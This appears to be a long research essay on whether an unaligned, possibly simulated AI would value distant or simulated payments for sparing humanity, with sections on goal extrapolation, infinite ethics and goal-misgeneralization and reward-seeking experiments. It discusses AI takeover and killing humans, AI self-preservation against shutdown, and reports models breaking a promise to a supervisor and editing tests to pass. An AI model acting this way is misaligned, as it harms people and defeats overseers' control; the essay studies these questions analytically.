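Even an AI that would value iron in the host world has to estimate whether any exists there, and all its evidence comes from inside the simulation. Joe Carlsmith has examined what such evidence can support in an analysis of simulation arguments, in which people infer their chance of being simulated from how many simulated observers there might be.

Some of these arguments start from the agent's picture of the world and conclude that the agent does not know where it is in that picture. One such argument is that if our descendants will simulate billions of people with lives like ours, we are probably among the simulated. Carlsmith replies that the picture usually contains enough detail to locate us. For example, he can see particular books on his shelf. If nobody in our descendants' simulations will have exactly those books, he is not one of the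 simulated people in that picture.

Carlsmith finds another version of the argument more convincing, though he remains wary of it. On this version, an agent should ask how likely various worlds were before it had observed anything. Carlsmith's bookshelf might stand in an original 21st century or in a simulated copy, and nothing about the books favours the original. If a world contains one original century and nine simulations of it, the shelf is equally likely to be in any of the ten, so he should give at most 10% of his credence in such worlds to being in the original.

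This version of the argument works even if the agent's descendants plan to simulate only squid people. A human who expects this should still consider worlds in which another species simulates humans who wrongly expect their descendants to simulate squid people. An AI may therefore conclude from the argument that it is in a simulation, yet learn almost nothing about who is running the simulation or whether they have iron.

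Carlsmith notices that people who think they may be simulated tend to assume they would be among the simulated people whose science happens to be true of the outside world too. That conflicts with the intuition that most simulated people would know very little about the outside world. But he doesn't consider the assumption crazy, because many of the fictional worlds people create resemble our own, and if simulators study their universe and copy what they find, the evidence inside the simulation depends on the facts outside.

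This uncertainty weakens an offer like Matolcsi's less than the iron example suggests. The AI can expect a reward only from simulators who care how it treats humans, and the most likely candidates resemble the humans around it. Suppose it gives a 20% chance to being in a simulation that such a civilisation runs using its own physics, 20% to being in a simulation that unknown beings run, and 60% to being in the real world. It expects nothing from the unknown beings. If it values the first group's iron like its own, sparing the humans brings an expected gain of 0.2 × 10 = 2 planets. The expected loss is at most one planet, even if it counts every simulated planet it gives up. The relevant probability is therefore the chance that the host world contains iron, given that its simulators would reward the AI. That could be high even if most possible host worlds contain no iron.

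### Four ways to count paperclips

A wish for more paperclips could extend across levels of reality in at least four ways.

- On the *own-level* reading, the AI counts paperclips in its own world, whatever they turn out to consist of.
- On the *every-level* reading, it also counts paperclips in the host world and in every simulation.
- On the *base-level* reading, it counts only paperclips in the world that nobody is simulating.
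- On the *computation* reading, it counts any process that carries out the right computation, wherever that happens and whatever the hardware.

| Reading | Host-world matter | Simulated paperclips elsewhere | Paperclips around the AI, if its world is a simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-level | No value as paperclips | No value | Full value |
| Every-level | Full value as paperclips, if the host world's physics allows them | Full value | Full value |
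| Base-level | Full value as paperclips, if the host world is the base level and its physics allows them | No value | No value |
| Computation | Valuable if it carries out the right computation, as a paperclip or as a computer | Full value, though a repeat of the same computation may add nothing | Full value |

The own-level reading is correct if the AI's goal covers only what its words refer to on Putnam's and Chalmers's accounts. On this reading, w is zero for paperclips in the host world and for simulations elsewhere, but the AI would still welcome extra planets inside its own simulation.

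An AI with the base-level reading might be the easiest to bargain with. If its world is a simulation, nothing around it has value to the AI, so it gives up nothing by sparing the humans and could gain ten planets. But somebody may be simulating the host world as well. If the AI puts the chance of that at 50%, the ten planets are worth five in expectation, and the credence it needs in Matolcsi's offer rises from about 9% to about 17%.

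Another reader of the story about the paranoid AI suggested a more practical version of this interpretation, in which the AI maximises paperclips in the outermost reality it can perceive or influence. It could then enjoy its reward without worrying about any levels above that. But the reader noted that such a goal doesn't specify how the AI should divide its effort between making paperclips now and searching for outer realities to influence. The search would be a problem for Matolcsi's scheme in particular, because his simulators stop any AI that starts testing whether its world is real.

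It is unclear which reading training would favour. Human writing probably discourages an AI from counting simulated paperclips elsewhere, because people don't normally count a paperclip in a computer game as a paperclip. But this fits the own-level and base-level readings equally well, because they differ only about what to value if one's own world is a simulation, and people usually speak as if it isn't. In a separate online discussion, one commenter argued that an AI built on a language model would by default care about the real world, because the people it learned to imitate do. That seems plausible, but "the real world" is ambiguous in the same way. For an AI in a simulation, it could mean either the simulated world or the world containing the computer that runs it.

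The behaviour of people who think they may be living in a simulation is some evidence about what humans value. According to another comment on the paranoid AI's story, some of them care about the presumed base reality, but only a little, and the commenter had never heard of anyone changing their life plans because of it. An AI that inherited this attitude would have a small w, which a generous enough offer could make up for. However, people may keep their plans because they don't know what would help the base reality, in which case their inaction shows little about how much they value it.

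### When value belongs to computations

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) formalizes the computation reading. It describes an ideal agent that values the computations physical processes carry out instead of the physical states themselves. To avoid ontological crises, Kosoy and Appel define the agent's goal in terms of programs and their outputs, which do not change when the agent adopts a new theory of physics.

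The agent then needs a way to tell which programs its universe is running. The central piece of mathematics, the bridge transform, computes this from a joint belief about physics and programs. Roughly, the universe is running a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different.

Suppose an agent doesn't know whether a program outputs 0 or 1, but believes a lamp is on with a probability of 90% if the output is 1 and 20% if it is 0. Because these probabilities differ by 70 percentage points, the bridge transform assigns a probability of at least 70% to the universe running the program. If the lamp were equally likely to be on in both cases, the minimum would be zero. The result is only a minimum, because a closer look at the world might reveal something else that depends on the program.

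The method requires the agent to have a particular kind of uncertainty about the output. Vanessa Kosoy explains in the comments that the universe would always count as running 2 + 2, whose output is already known. Ordinary probabilities are not enough either, since nearly every program would then count as running all the time. The method therefore uses an infra-Bayesian agent, which considers a set of probability distributions without saying how likely each one is, and judges each option by the worst of them.

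Kosoy and Appel show how to give this agent more familiar goals. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and a glider is a small pattern that moves across it. An agent that wants gliders regards a history of the grid as real if the universe runs the computations that produce it. A goal about diamonds works the same way, with a theory of physics in place of the game's rules. But someone has to choose the theory. A definition of diamond from classical physics and one from quantum mechanics might apply to the same things in our universe and different things in another. Kosoy and Appel compare this to Twin Earth and say that neither choice is the correct one.

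This largely removes the iron problem. A host world with no iron can still simulate iron in detail, and this agent values a simulated paperclip as much as any other. The simulators would need enough computing power, and they and the AI would have to agree on which computations the simulators' computer was running. Kosoy and Appel leave open whether that question has an objective answer.

Even so, the agent might not value what it is offered. In the goals that Kosoy and Appel construct, the agent judges a universe by the best history that universe runs, not by the sum of its histories. If another AI has already filled a galaxy with paperclips, a separate history with ten planets' worth adds nothing, so w for those ten planets is zero. Running the same history twice adds nothing either. Kosoy says a goal could also sum over programs. The ten planets would then add something, provided the computation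 was new.

The theory places one restriction on every goal, which is roughly that running more computations can never make things worse. It follows that w cannot be negative, that the destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome, and that adding a separate world never does harm. Kosoy calls the conflict between this rule and human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, because people can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. The objection does not apply to a paperclip maximiser, for which nothing is worse than a world without paperclips.

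Kosoy's best guess is that all sufficiently advanced minds eventually become agents of roughly this type. If so, an AI might arrive at the computation reading by reflection, even if training had given it another. But even if the guess is right, the theory doesn't require that reading. Kosoy and Appel mention that one could design a goal that counts only the copies in "baseline reality", which would be a base-level reading expressed in the same mathematics.

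Kosoy and Appel also want their agent to resist a plan much like Matolcsi's. In their example, a superintelligence in one universe simulates the surroundings of an AI in another, so that the AI becomes overwhelmingly confident that it is in the simulation and takes an irreversible step in the simulator's favour. This works on an AI that looks for the simplest explanation of its inputs. To explain them by ordinary physics, the AI needs extra rules for where it is in the universe and how its sensors work, and a simulator can make those rules simpler in the simulation. Kosoy and Appel's agent doesn't need such rules, so the simulation loses this advantage. An AI that readily valued simulated paperclips might therefore be unusually hard to convince that it was in a simulation, although Matolcsi's offer doesn't require it to be overwhelmingly confident of that.

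## Which kinds of goals would give a distant payment any value?

A goal can cover a distant place and still give no value to a payment there. Kosoy and Appel's agent, for example, judges a universe only by its best history. Even if an AI's goal counts a distant object exactly as much as a nearby one, the value of ten distant planets to the AI depends on how the goal adds things up.

| What the AI wants | Value of ten distant planets |
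|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | Ten nearby planets |
| More paperclips, with diminishing returns | Ten nearby planets, if a great many paperclips already exist elsewhere |
| At least 1,000 obelisks | Almost nothing in a large universe |
| A larger share of all matter in paperclips | Ten nearby planets |
| A higher average quality of paperclip | Nothing, unless the new ones are better than average |
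| Its own survival | Nothing, unless the planets keep it running or copies count |
| A high reward signal | Nothing, unless the payer can reach the signal |
| The welfare of one particular person | Nothing, unless the payer can help that person |

### Elephants beyond the light cone

An AI with the first goal values paperclips in proportion to their total number, so ten more planets of them are worth ten times as much as one more, however many exist elsewhere. The 9% threshold for Matolcsi's offer is based on this goal.

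Many human values have diminishing returns. For example, most people think it is worse for a species to fall from 1,000 members to none than from 1,001,000 to 1,000,000. A participant in an online discussion of this intuition asked whether people should pay less to save the last thousand elephants on Earth if a million more live on a planet just outside our light cone, too far away for us ever to interact with it.

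Suppose the value of elephants is the square root of their number. If there are none elsewhere, Earth's last thousand are worth √1,000, or about 31.6. If there are a million on the distant planet, Earth's thousand add √1,001,000 − √1,000,000, or about 0.5, so discovering the distant elephants would make Earth's about 63 times less valuable.

The participants disagreed about what to conclude. One thought the example showed that valuing things outside the light cone is absurd, and preferred to weight things by how likely one is to interact with them. Another would pay the same whether or not the distant elephants existed, and would say so even if they lived in a bunker elsewhere in the solar system with a video feed to Earth. This person apparently saw the loss as the extinction of Earth's elephants, which elephants elsewhere do not prevent. The participant who posed the question would probably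 also pay the same, but suspected this was a mistake.

Diminishing returns can make an AI willing to trade for even a small chance of payment, provided it values only the paperclips it makes itself, including any it makes on planets it receives from simulators. Suppose its utility is the square root of the number of planets it fills with paperclips, and it expects to fill a million if its world is real. Giving up one of them would lower its utility by 1,000 − √999,999, or about 0.0005. If its world is a simulation, receiving ten planets would raise its utility from zero to √10, or about 3.2. It would therefore accept the trade if it thought the probability that it was in a simulation was at least about 0.016%.

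With the wide reading, that advantage disappears. If other AIs have already filled a trillion planets beyond the horizon, each extra planet adds about the same tiny amount to the square root, whether it comes from the simulators or from sparing nobody on Earth. The gain is therefore ten times the loss again, and the threshold is back at 9%. With a large enough background, any smooth goal behaves like a plain total for changes this small.

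The background matters for the payers too. Matolcsi says the trade is possible because some humans value each additional planet less than the one before. But a human who valued additional people the same way, counting everyone in the universe, might care little about one more Earth. Matolcsi's own motive is that he doesn't want his friends and their children to die.

### A thousand obelisks

A bounded goal has a point at which it is complete. For example, an AI might assign a utility of 1 to any world with at least 1,000 obelisks, wherever they are, and 0 to any other world.

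If an AI wants only that 1,000 obelisks exist somewhere, then in a large universe somebody has probably built them already. Suppose each region the size of ours has a one-in-a-million chance of containing 1,000 obelisks, and there are ten million such regions. The chance that none of them does is about e^−10, or 1 in 22,000, so building its own obelisks raises the chance that the AI's goal is met by at most that much. With more regions the chance shrinks further, and with infinitely many independent ones it is zero, which leaves the AI no reason to build any.

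A payment of ten planets covered in obelisks is worth at most the same 1 in 22,000, even if the AI is sure of receiving it. It is probably worth less. The payment matters only if nobody else has built 1,000 obelisks, and a universe where that is true is more likely to have few civilisations, and so nobody to make the payment. An AI with this goal would do best to plan as though it were alone.

Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), which is about cooperation between agents that can never communicate, describes a similar case. A civilisation of mathematicians wants interesting mathematical knowledge to exist, so rediscovering a result that anyone already knows adds nothing. Oesterheld has to assume a finite universe, because in an infinite one every theorem might already be known to some Boltzmann brain, an observer that forms through random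 fluctuations.

It would be strange for training to produce an AI that gave up on building obelisks because of cosmology, and this is some evidence that such goals would be learned narrowly. Training cannot distinguish the two readings of a plain total because distant paperclips cancel out of every comparison between actions, but distant obelisks do not cancel out when the goal is to reach 1,000. An AI that counts them compares the chance that the total reaches 1,000 if it builds with the chance if it doesn't. If it is sure that the distant obelisks are enough, the chances are equal and it has no reason to build. Developers who reward building would then give it a low score, and training would change its goal.

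The pressure is weaker than it first seems. It exists only if the AI thinks about the distant universe while it works, and a model that has read about cosmology might not apply that knowledge to a building task. A strict maximiser would also keep building for the sake of the 1 in 22,000, as long as building didn't interfere with anything else it wanted.

Most tasks developers give AIs are bounded. An AI told to fix a bug gets no credit for an identical bug that a programmer in another galaxy fixed. Thousands of such tasks might teach the AI a general habit of considering only its own surroundings, which it could then apply to a goal such as making paperclips. But these tasks usually name a particular program or file, so the AI could learn to work on the file it is given without learning anything about how far a goal extends when no limits are stated.

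### Shares and averages

If an AI wants paperclips to make up as large a share of all matter as possible, its gain and its loss are both divided by the same total, so ten planets are still worth ten times as much as one. The result changes if the AI cares about the share of its own universe, whichever universe that turns out to be. Suppose its apparent universe has a billion planets and the host world has a hundred billion. Giving up one planet loses a billionth of the apparent universe, while gaining ten planets in the host world adds only a ten-billionth of that world. The gain is a tenth of the loss, so the AI needs a credence of about 91% that it is in a simulation before the trade is worthwhile.

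One of Matolcsi's refinements is to simulate an Earth in a much smaller universe than the real one, so that the AI will suspect that the world outside is vast and that even a tiny fraction of it is worth having. This might work on an AI that values the total number of paperclips, but it would backfire on one that wants a share of its universe, because ten planets are a smaller share of a larger host world.

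An AI that values the average quality of paperclips is even harder to pay. Suppose there are 1,000 planets' worth of paperclips, with an average quality of 5 on some scale. Adding more planets of quality 5 leaves the average at 5, however many there are. Adding ten planets of quality 8 raises it to 5.03, while adding ten of quality 3 lowers it to 4.98, so the AI would give something up to prevent the lower-quality gift.

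An AI might also doubt that a distant payment will come, however much it would value it. Matolcsi imagines an AI that is miserable in proportion to the share of the universe that isn't paperclips but still doesn't want anyone to shut it down. He thinks simulators should create only beings that will end up glad to exist. An AI that knew this, and found itself miserable, could conclude that nobody who follows this rule was simulating it, and so expect no reward for sparing anyone. Matolcsi thinks such an AI is unlikely, and he would keep his rule even if it had this effect.

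### Survival, reward and particular people

For an AI that wants to survive, the wide reading of its goal depends on what else counts as that AI. If it wants at least one copy of itself to exist somewhere, it is in the same position as the obelisk builder, since a large universe probably contains a copy that will survive whatever happens here. If it wants as many copies as possible, ten planets are valuable because they can hold a great many computers. If it cares only about the particular process that is running, nobody beyond the horizon can do anything for it, but its simulators can, because they decide whether that process continues.

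An AI that wants a high reward signal would place no value on ten planets in themselves, just as an agent whose goal concerned only its inputs placed none on the far room. Simulators could set the AI's signal to the maximum and keep it there using little electricity. A distant stranger could do this only for some other machine, which would matter to the AI only if it cared about that machine's signal. Experiments are needed to determine whether existing models want reward in this sense.

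Goals about particular individuals leave a payer with even less to offer. Suppose an AI wants one of its developers to be happy. Filling planets with happy strangers would not serve that goal, and making a copy of the developer happy would serve it only if the AI accepted the copy as a substitute. Oesterheld gives the extreme example of the Namuhs, an imaginary species in an unreachable part of the multiverse who care only about other Namuhs. They cannot exist under our laws of physics, and they do not value simulated Namuhs, so nobody here can help them.

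Matolcsi expects that training on human data could give an AI strong preferences about the humans around it. If its world is a simulation, those humans may be actors or beings without consciousness, and the AI could lose interest in them when it found out. The simulators might also be unwilling to give the AI what it wants, in which case Matolcsi would look for a substitute. For an AI that loves hunting foxes, he suggests offering 30 planets instead of 10, on condition that it hunts only robot foxes, which cannot suffer. If it enjoys hunting those half as much, the 30 planets are worth as much to it as 15 with real foxes.

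### When the total is infinite

For an AI with a wide, additive goal, ten planets are worth ten times as much as one only if the total is finite. If space is infinite and AIs make paperclips throughout it, the number of paperclips is infinite, and adding ten planets or subtracting one leaves it infinite. The AI would then have no reason to accept the payment, refuse it, or make paperclips at all. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Infinite Ethics* raises the same problem for ethics. Under a theory that people should maximise the total value in the universe, they would have no reason to prefer one finite act to another.

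Tarsney and Wilkinson note in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that one might respond to an infinite universe by giving up either additivity, the rule that value is a sum, or impartiality, the rule that value counts the same everywhere. An AI that gave up impartiality could decide to value nearby paperclips more than distant ones, so learning that the universe is infinite might narrow its goal.

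A paperclip-maximizing AI could also replace the total with a density, the number of paperclips per unit of volume in larger and larger spheres. A single payment doesn't change this either, because the paperclips from ten planets, divided by an ever larger volume, approach zero. Only a change in infinitely many places can alter a density. *On infinite ethics* describes a causal way to make such a change, which would need unusual physics, and an acausal way, which relies on the many agents elsewhere whose choices are correlated with one's own.

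Suppose every large block of space contains, on average, ten AIs facing the same decision, nine on real planets and one in a simulation. If they all spare the humans, each block loses nine planets' worth of paperclips and gains ten in payment, so the density of paperclips rises. The AI's credence that it is simulated is 10%, just over the usual threshold of 9%, so the original calculation works again, but only for an AI that treats its choice as evidence about what the others choose. An AI that considers only the effects of its own action cannot change the density, so it would be indifferent between all its options.

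Another option is to give every place a weight, or measure, with the weights adding up to a finite number. The ratio of the payer's weight to the AI's then takes the place of w, so ten planets at the payer's location are worth ten times that ratio in planets here. If an AI's weights halve with every 10 billion light years, a payer 40 billion light years away has 1/16 the weight of the AI's own location. Ten planets there are worth about 0.6 of a planet here, and the required credence is 62%. Such weights depend on where the AI is, so copies of it in different places would disagree about them, as they did about the moving horizon.

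Greenblatt expects infinite ethics to settle on some measure of this kind, which would mean giving up more to influence places with a higher measure, though he says people may disagree about what the measure is. Matolcsi admits that simply counting simulations may not be valid in an infinite universe. If simulated worlds turned out to have a low measure, he would use real planets under an artificial sky instead, and he can't see why those would have a lower measure than Earth.

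*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) offers a method that keeps both additivity and impartiality. The method represents an infinite sum by the list of its running totals. The list for 1 + 1 + 1 + … is 1, 2, 3, …, which stands for an infinite number written ω. The list for 2 + 2 + 2 + … is 2, 4, 6, …, which stands for 2ω. These are hyperreal numbers, and they follow the ordinary rules of arithmetic, so ω + 10 is greater than ω by exactly 10.

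Some sums have no definite value under this method. The running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … alternate between positive and negative, and whether the result is a positive or a negative infinite number depends on an arbitrary choice made in constructing the hyperreals. But adding 7 to one term raises the sum by 7 whatever the choice, and this is enough for a payer because the AI only has to compare the universe with and without the payment. An AI that reasoned this way would value ten planets at ten, however many paperclips already existed, but nothing in training would require it to reason this way.

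### Values that reach across the universe

In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden asks what values an agent needs to take part in acausal cooperation between distant civilisations. Finnveden calls an agent's values "universe-wide" if, supposing the agent could have a sufficiently large impact outside its light cone, that impact would dominate its choice between actions.

An AI that adds up paperclips passes even if it gives distant ones a weight of only 0.001, because a thousandth of a large enough number outweighs anything nearby. An AI whose concern for distant paperclips stops growing at the value of five nearby planets fails. It could still accept Matolcsi's offer, since a credence of about 17% is enough to justify risking a loss of one planet for a gain of five. So a payer who wants only one planet spared doesn't need the AI's values to be universe-wide.

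Finnveden thinks that misaligned AIs may lack universe-wide values by default, and may not accept acausal reasoning in any case. He adds that acausal cooperation can save humanity only if someone far away values preserving civilisations like ours more than the other things they could do with the same resources.

Oesterheld gives five conditions, all of which values must meet. For each condition, the right-hand column gives an example of a goal that fails it.

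| Condition | A goal that fails |
|---|---|
| The agent cares about the state of the world, beyond its own mental states and actions | A high reward signal |
| It cares about what happens where other cooperators may be | Paperclips within a fixed distance of Earth |
| Others can work out its values in enough detail | A goal that nobody could reconstruct from the AI's training |
| Others have the power to serve those values | The happiness of one person on Earth |
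| Everybody ends up better off by cooperating | Paperclips, if the other side wants staples and needs the same steel |

The last example comes from Oesterheld's story of two monarchs in separate universes, a queen who wants paperclips and a king who wants staples. Each has 100 tons of steel, and any steel they use for the other's goal is lost to their own. Matolcsi's trade avoids this problem because some humans would rather save an Earth than own ten more planets. His simulators also avoid two of the other conditions, because the AI spends the planets itself and the simulators can reach its reward signal.

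As evidence on the second condition, Oesterheld cites how people treat distance. Most people in rich countries would rescue a child from a nearby pond, but they give little to charity and prefer local causes even when the money would do more good abroad. He infers that people care about distant events, but less than about near ones. An AI that inherited this pattern would have a w between 0 and 1.

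What people want can also change with distance. Someone who supports legal cannabis may be unhappy if their own daughter smokes it regularly. An AI that learned from people could want one thing nearby and another in distant galaxies, so a payer who had watched it make paperclips might still offer it the wrong payment.

A low w may be impossible to distinguish from a low credence. Some people dismiss distant parts of the multiverse because the idea sounds absurd. Oesterheld remarks that when a belief makes no testable prediction, there may be no clear practical difference between doubting that a place exists and not caring about it.

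### Caring only about the real world

Anthony DiGiovanni, commenting under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, wrote that he intrinsically cares only about the real world. He was contrasting it with worlds that don't exist. Galaxies beyond the horizon are real if they exist, and so is a host world, so an AI with this attitude could value a payment in either place.

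A goal that covers everything that actually exists, including places the AI can never observe, would give no value to a payment from a civilisation that only might have existed. Suppose there is only one history, nobody lives beyond the AI's cosmic horizon, and humanity has failed at alignment. Then the successful humans who would have paid the AI never existed, and an AI with this goal that knew all this would have no reason to spare anyone in return for their payment.

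DiGiovanni was arguing with Wei Dai about decision theories that tell an agent to keep to the policy it would have chosen before it knew which world was real. In their example, a driver will help a traveller only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay on reaching a cash machine. Before the journey, the traveller wants to be someone who pays, but once at the machine, the traveller is better off keeping the money. Dai was puzzled that an agent who cares only about the one real world would want to bind its later self, which knows more about which world that is. DiGiovanni replied that the later self faces different incentives.

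Matolcsi's AI is in the traveller's position, since it would rather have the planet once it knows that its world is real. Because it has to rewrite its code before then, it needn't care about nonexistent worlds before or after. Greenblatt made the related point that even for humans who care only about a single base universe, the scheme could save lives there.

### Are modest AIs easier to bargain with?

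Matolcsi thinks humanity's position is even better if the AI wants only to survive, to protect its reward signal or to finish a large but bounded task. Such an AI would gain little from one more planet in the real world and has a strong reason to avoid being shut down in a simulation. This is plausible if its goal concerns itself or a task in front of it, because the simulators control both. Such a narrow goal would make an offer of distant paperclips worthless, but here it gives the simulators something to bargain with. The argument fails for an AI that would be content with 1,000 obelisks anywhere, because that AI has little to gain from a payment.

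They would have to change the terms, however, because the basic offer leaves even an uncooperative AI a server, which is all that an AI that only wants to survive would want. Matolcsi therefore proposes tying these AIs' chance of survival to how they act. An AI that harms the humans would have at most a 25% chance, one that spares them but keeps power would have 50%, and one that hands power to a successor aligned with humanity would be certain to survive. The successor may be guaranteed to protect the old AI and leave it room for its task. He keeps the lowest chance above zero because he wants every AI to gain from having been created and doesn't want the offer to count as a threat.

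Suppose that on a real Earth the AI would survive with a probability of 99% if it killed the humans, 98% if it spared them and 90% if it handed over power. Sparing them beats killing them when

0.25 × q > 0.01 × (1 − q),

which means a credence above about 4%. Handing over power becomes the best choice above about 14%. Humanity could then recover nearly everything, whereas an AI that adds up paperclips would give it one planet.

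The result depends heavily on how dangerous the humans are. If leaving them alive cut the AI's chance of survival by ten percentage points instead of one, it would need a credence of about 29% to spare them. At 2.5 points, this AI would have the same 9% threshold as the paperclip maximiser. Habryka, another commenter, argued that much of the downside of leaving humanity alive is this risk to the AI's survival, since a year's delay gives somebody time to build a hostile rival. Matolcsi accepted that a takeover could be very violent but didn't see why it would require hunting down everyone in Argentina. His rules also let the AI stop humans from building other dangerous AIs, which should remove much of the risk.

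An AI that wants to survive could also make itself a better offer. It could conquer the universe, simulate its own early life many times and let every copy live. Each copy would then have a reason to keep power, because it would probably be in one of those simulations. Matolcsi doesn't know whether an AI would prefer this to handing over power. He concedes that the handover plan fails if the AI follows the kind of decision theory Dai and DiGiovanni were debating, and that it is likely to fail for other reasons too. He still expects such an AI to spare the humans, because doing so would use few of its resources and noticeably improve its chances if humans are running the simulation.

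## What do experiments on existing models show about goals outside their training range?

No experiment can test directly whether an AI's goal covers a place it can never observe. Researchers can test how a learned goal extends to situations that were left out of training but can still be checked, such as a coin in a new position. They can also tell a model about a remote reward and record its response, though this will depend partly on whether the model believes them.

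### When the coin moves

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the video game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural-network agent on 100,000 randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the left and is rewarded only for reaching a coin, which requires getting past monsters and other obstacles. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In test levels with the coin in a random place, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end.

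An agent that runs right will reach many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and measured how often this happens. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a simple program that always moved right and sometimes jumped got it in 55.50%. They think the small difference may come from the agent's skill at avoiding obstacles. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

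Langosco and colleagues found that agents became much more likely to pursue the coin if just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) spread coins over only the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent still learned to collect them anywhere.

That result gives some support to the wide reading, because the agent applied its goal to parts of the level where it had never found a coin. The results from the maze game were less encouraging. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the top right corner, then enlarged the region where the cheese could appear. The mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. In both games, the remedy also needed levels that exposed the wrong goal, and a region that can't be observed can't provide such levels.

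The new levels did not simply confuse these agents. In similar experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored their agents on the unintended goal, and the agents did better at it when they did worse at the intended one.

In another test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent needed keys to open chests but got a reward only for opening the chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key, although half of them were useless. This matters to anyone planning an offer to an AI, because one that made paperclips could likewise come to value steel wire, and planets full of paperclips would then be the wrong thing to offer it.

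In the other test, the CoinRun agent could run through the end wall. One part of the agent chooses its actions, and another estimates how much reward is coming. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, even though the second part's estimate was highest just before the wall. The two parts had learned different goals from the same coins. A larger network could similarly contain parts that value distant paperclips differently, and no single w would describe it.

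Armstrong and colleagues also tried to repair the CoinRun agent with a proprietary algorithm for concept extrapolation. The agent explored 50 test levels without any reward and formed two hypotheses about its goal. It could then show a person one picture typical of each. Once the person had picked the coin, the agent trained on that goal in the new levels and then got the coin in 71.70% of them. Someone could just as easily tell an AI whether distant paperclips count. But the CoinRun agent still needed to train in the new levels after getting its answer, and an AI can't train in places beyond its horizon.

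### Preferences between objects an agent has never seen

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for patterns in how goals extend. They trained 108 agents to fetch a particular coloured shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes, then trained 96 of them a second time, usually with a different target. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects. The tests covered all 276 pairs of 24 objects, which included a colour and two shapes that none of these agents had encountered in training.

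The agents behaved as if they ranked the objects, rather than wandering at random. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, calculated much like a chess player's rating. The scores were about 90% accurate at predicting which object an agent would reach more often in pairs left out of the calculation. Training had never rewarded this ranking. This is some evidence that a learned goal can extend to new cases in a fairly definite way, even if nobody chose how it would extend.

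The ranking depended on which features stood out and on the order of training. Shape usually mattered more than colour, although an agent in one of the earlier experiments, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Agents also kept the values they had learned in the first stage after the second. If the two targets shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more strongly, and it valued the new feature much less than it otherwise would have.

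Whenever an AI that makes paperclips gets a reward, the paperclips are nearby. These results suggest that if earlier training had already taught it to value paperclips, later rewards would mostly strengthen that value and do little to make it value nearness, which favours the wide reading. If earlier training had taught it to attend to whatever was in front of it, that would favour the narrow reading instead. The comparison is loose because Brown and Young used small networks that saw each maze as an image, with every object in view.

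### What a model does for its grader

A language model may learn to want approval from its grader, the automatic process that scores its work in training. It would then behave just like a model that wants what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, separated the two motives by changing what models believe (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

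Researchers train two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. The first copy's documents describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. The second copy's documents describe the reverse. Both copies then do the same coding tasks. If the first used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 20%, the gap would be 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. If the copies followed users' preferences instead, the gap would be in the other direction.

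The documents have to describe two parties who disagree. In early trials they described only one, and models inferred that the other parties would like whatever that one liked. Højmark and colleagues checked the final method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

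They then applied it to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gaps in the grader's favour grew during training, while the gaps between other parties changed much less. In a separate test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

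| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. The AI safety group Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks that they learned to pass by editing the tests. This training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

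Some models seem to want reward, at least in part and on coding tasks. If that motive dominated in an AI that took over, only someone who could affect its reward signal could give it what it wanted. But the method does not distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to another goal. In the second case, how much the model would value something done for it far away would depend on that other goal.

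The results also don't settle who counts as a grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that when no grader is present, the approval the model was pursuing is undefined. Simulators who watch an AI and reward it for good behaviour pose a similar problem, because they resemble graders only in some ways.

The same method could test this. One copy's documents would describe a distant civilisation that rewards comprehensions and a grader that rewards loops, and the other copy's documents would swap those preferences. If the first copy used more comprehensions than the second, that would show that remote approval can outweigh the grader's. If the copies did not differ, the result would be harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times to get reliable results, and models often failed to recall the new facts during a task. A model also has a clearer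 concept of its grader than of a civilisation it has never dealt with.

### Rewards from the future

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research considers how reward-seeking AIs might respond to rewards that come later or from unexpected sources. In *Fitness-Seekers*, he argues that wanting reward is only one of several motives that training might produce. An AI could want to get a high reward for the current episode, to get credit from the training algorithm for a single action, or to be the model that the developers deploy. These motives would usually lead to the same behaviour in training.

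There is a good case that only local incentives would matter to such an AI, because reasoning about distant parties who might reward it would never have raised its score in training. Mallen suggests that an AI may gradually lose kinds of reasoning it never uses in training. He is discussing AIs that seek reward only to serve a long-term goal, but the argument seems to apply to reasoning about remote rewards too.

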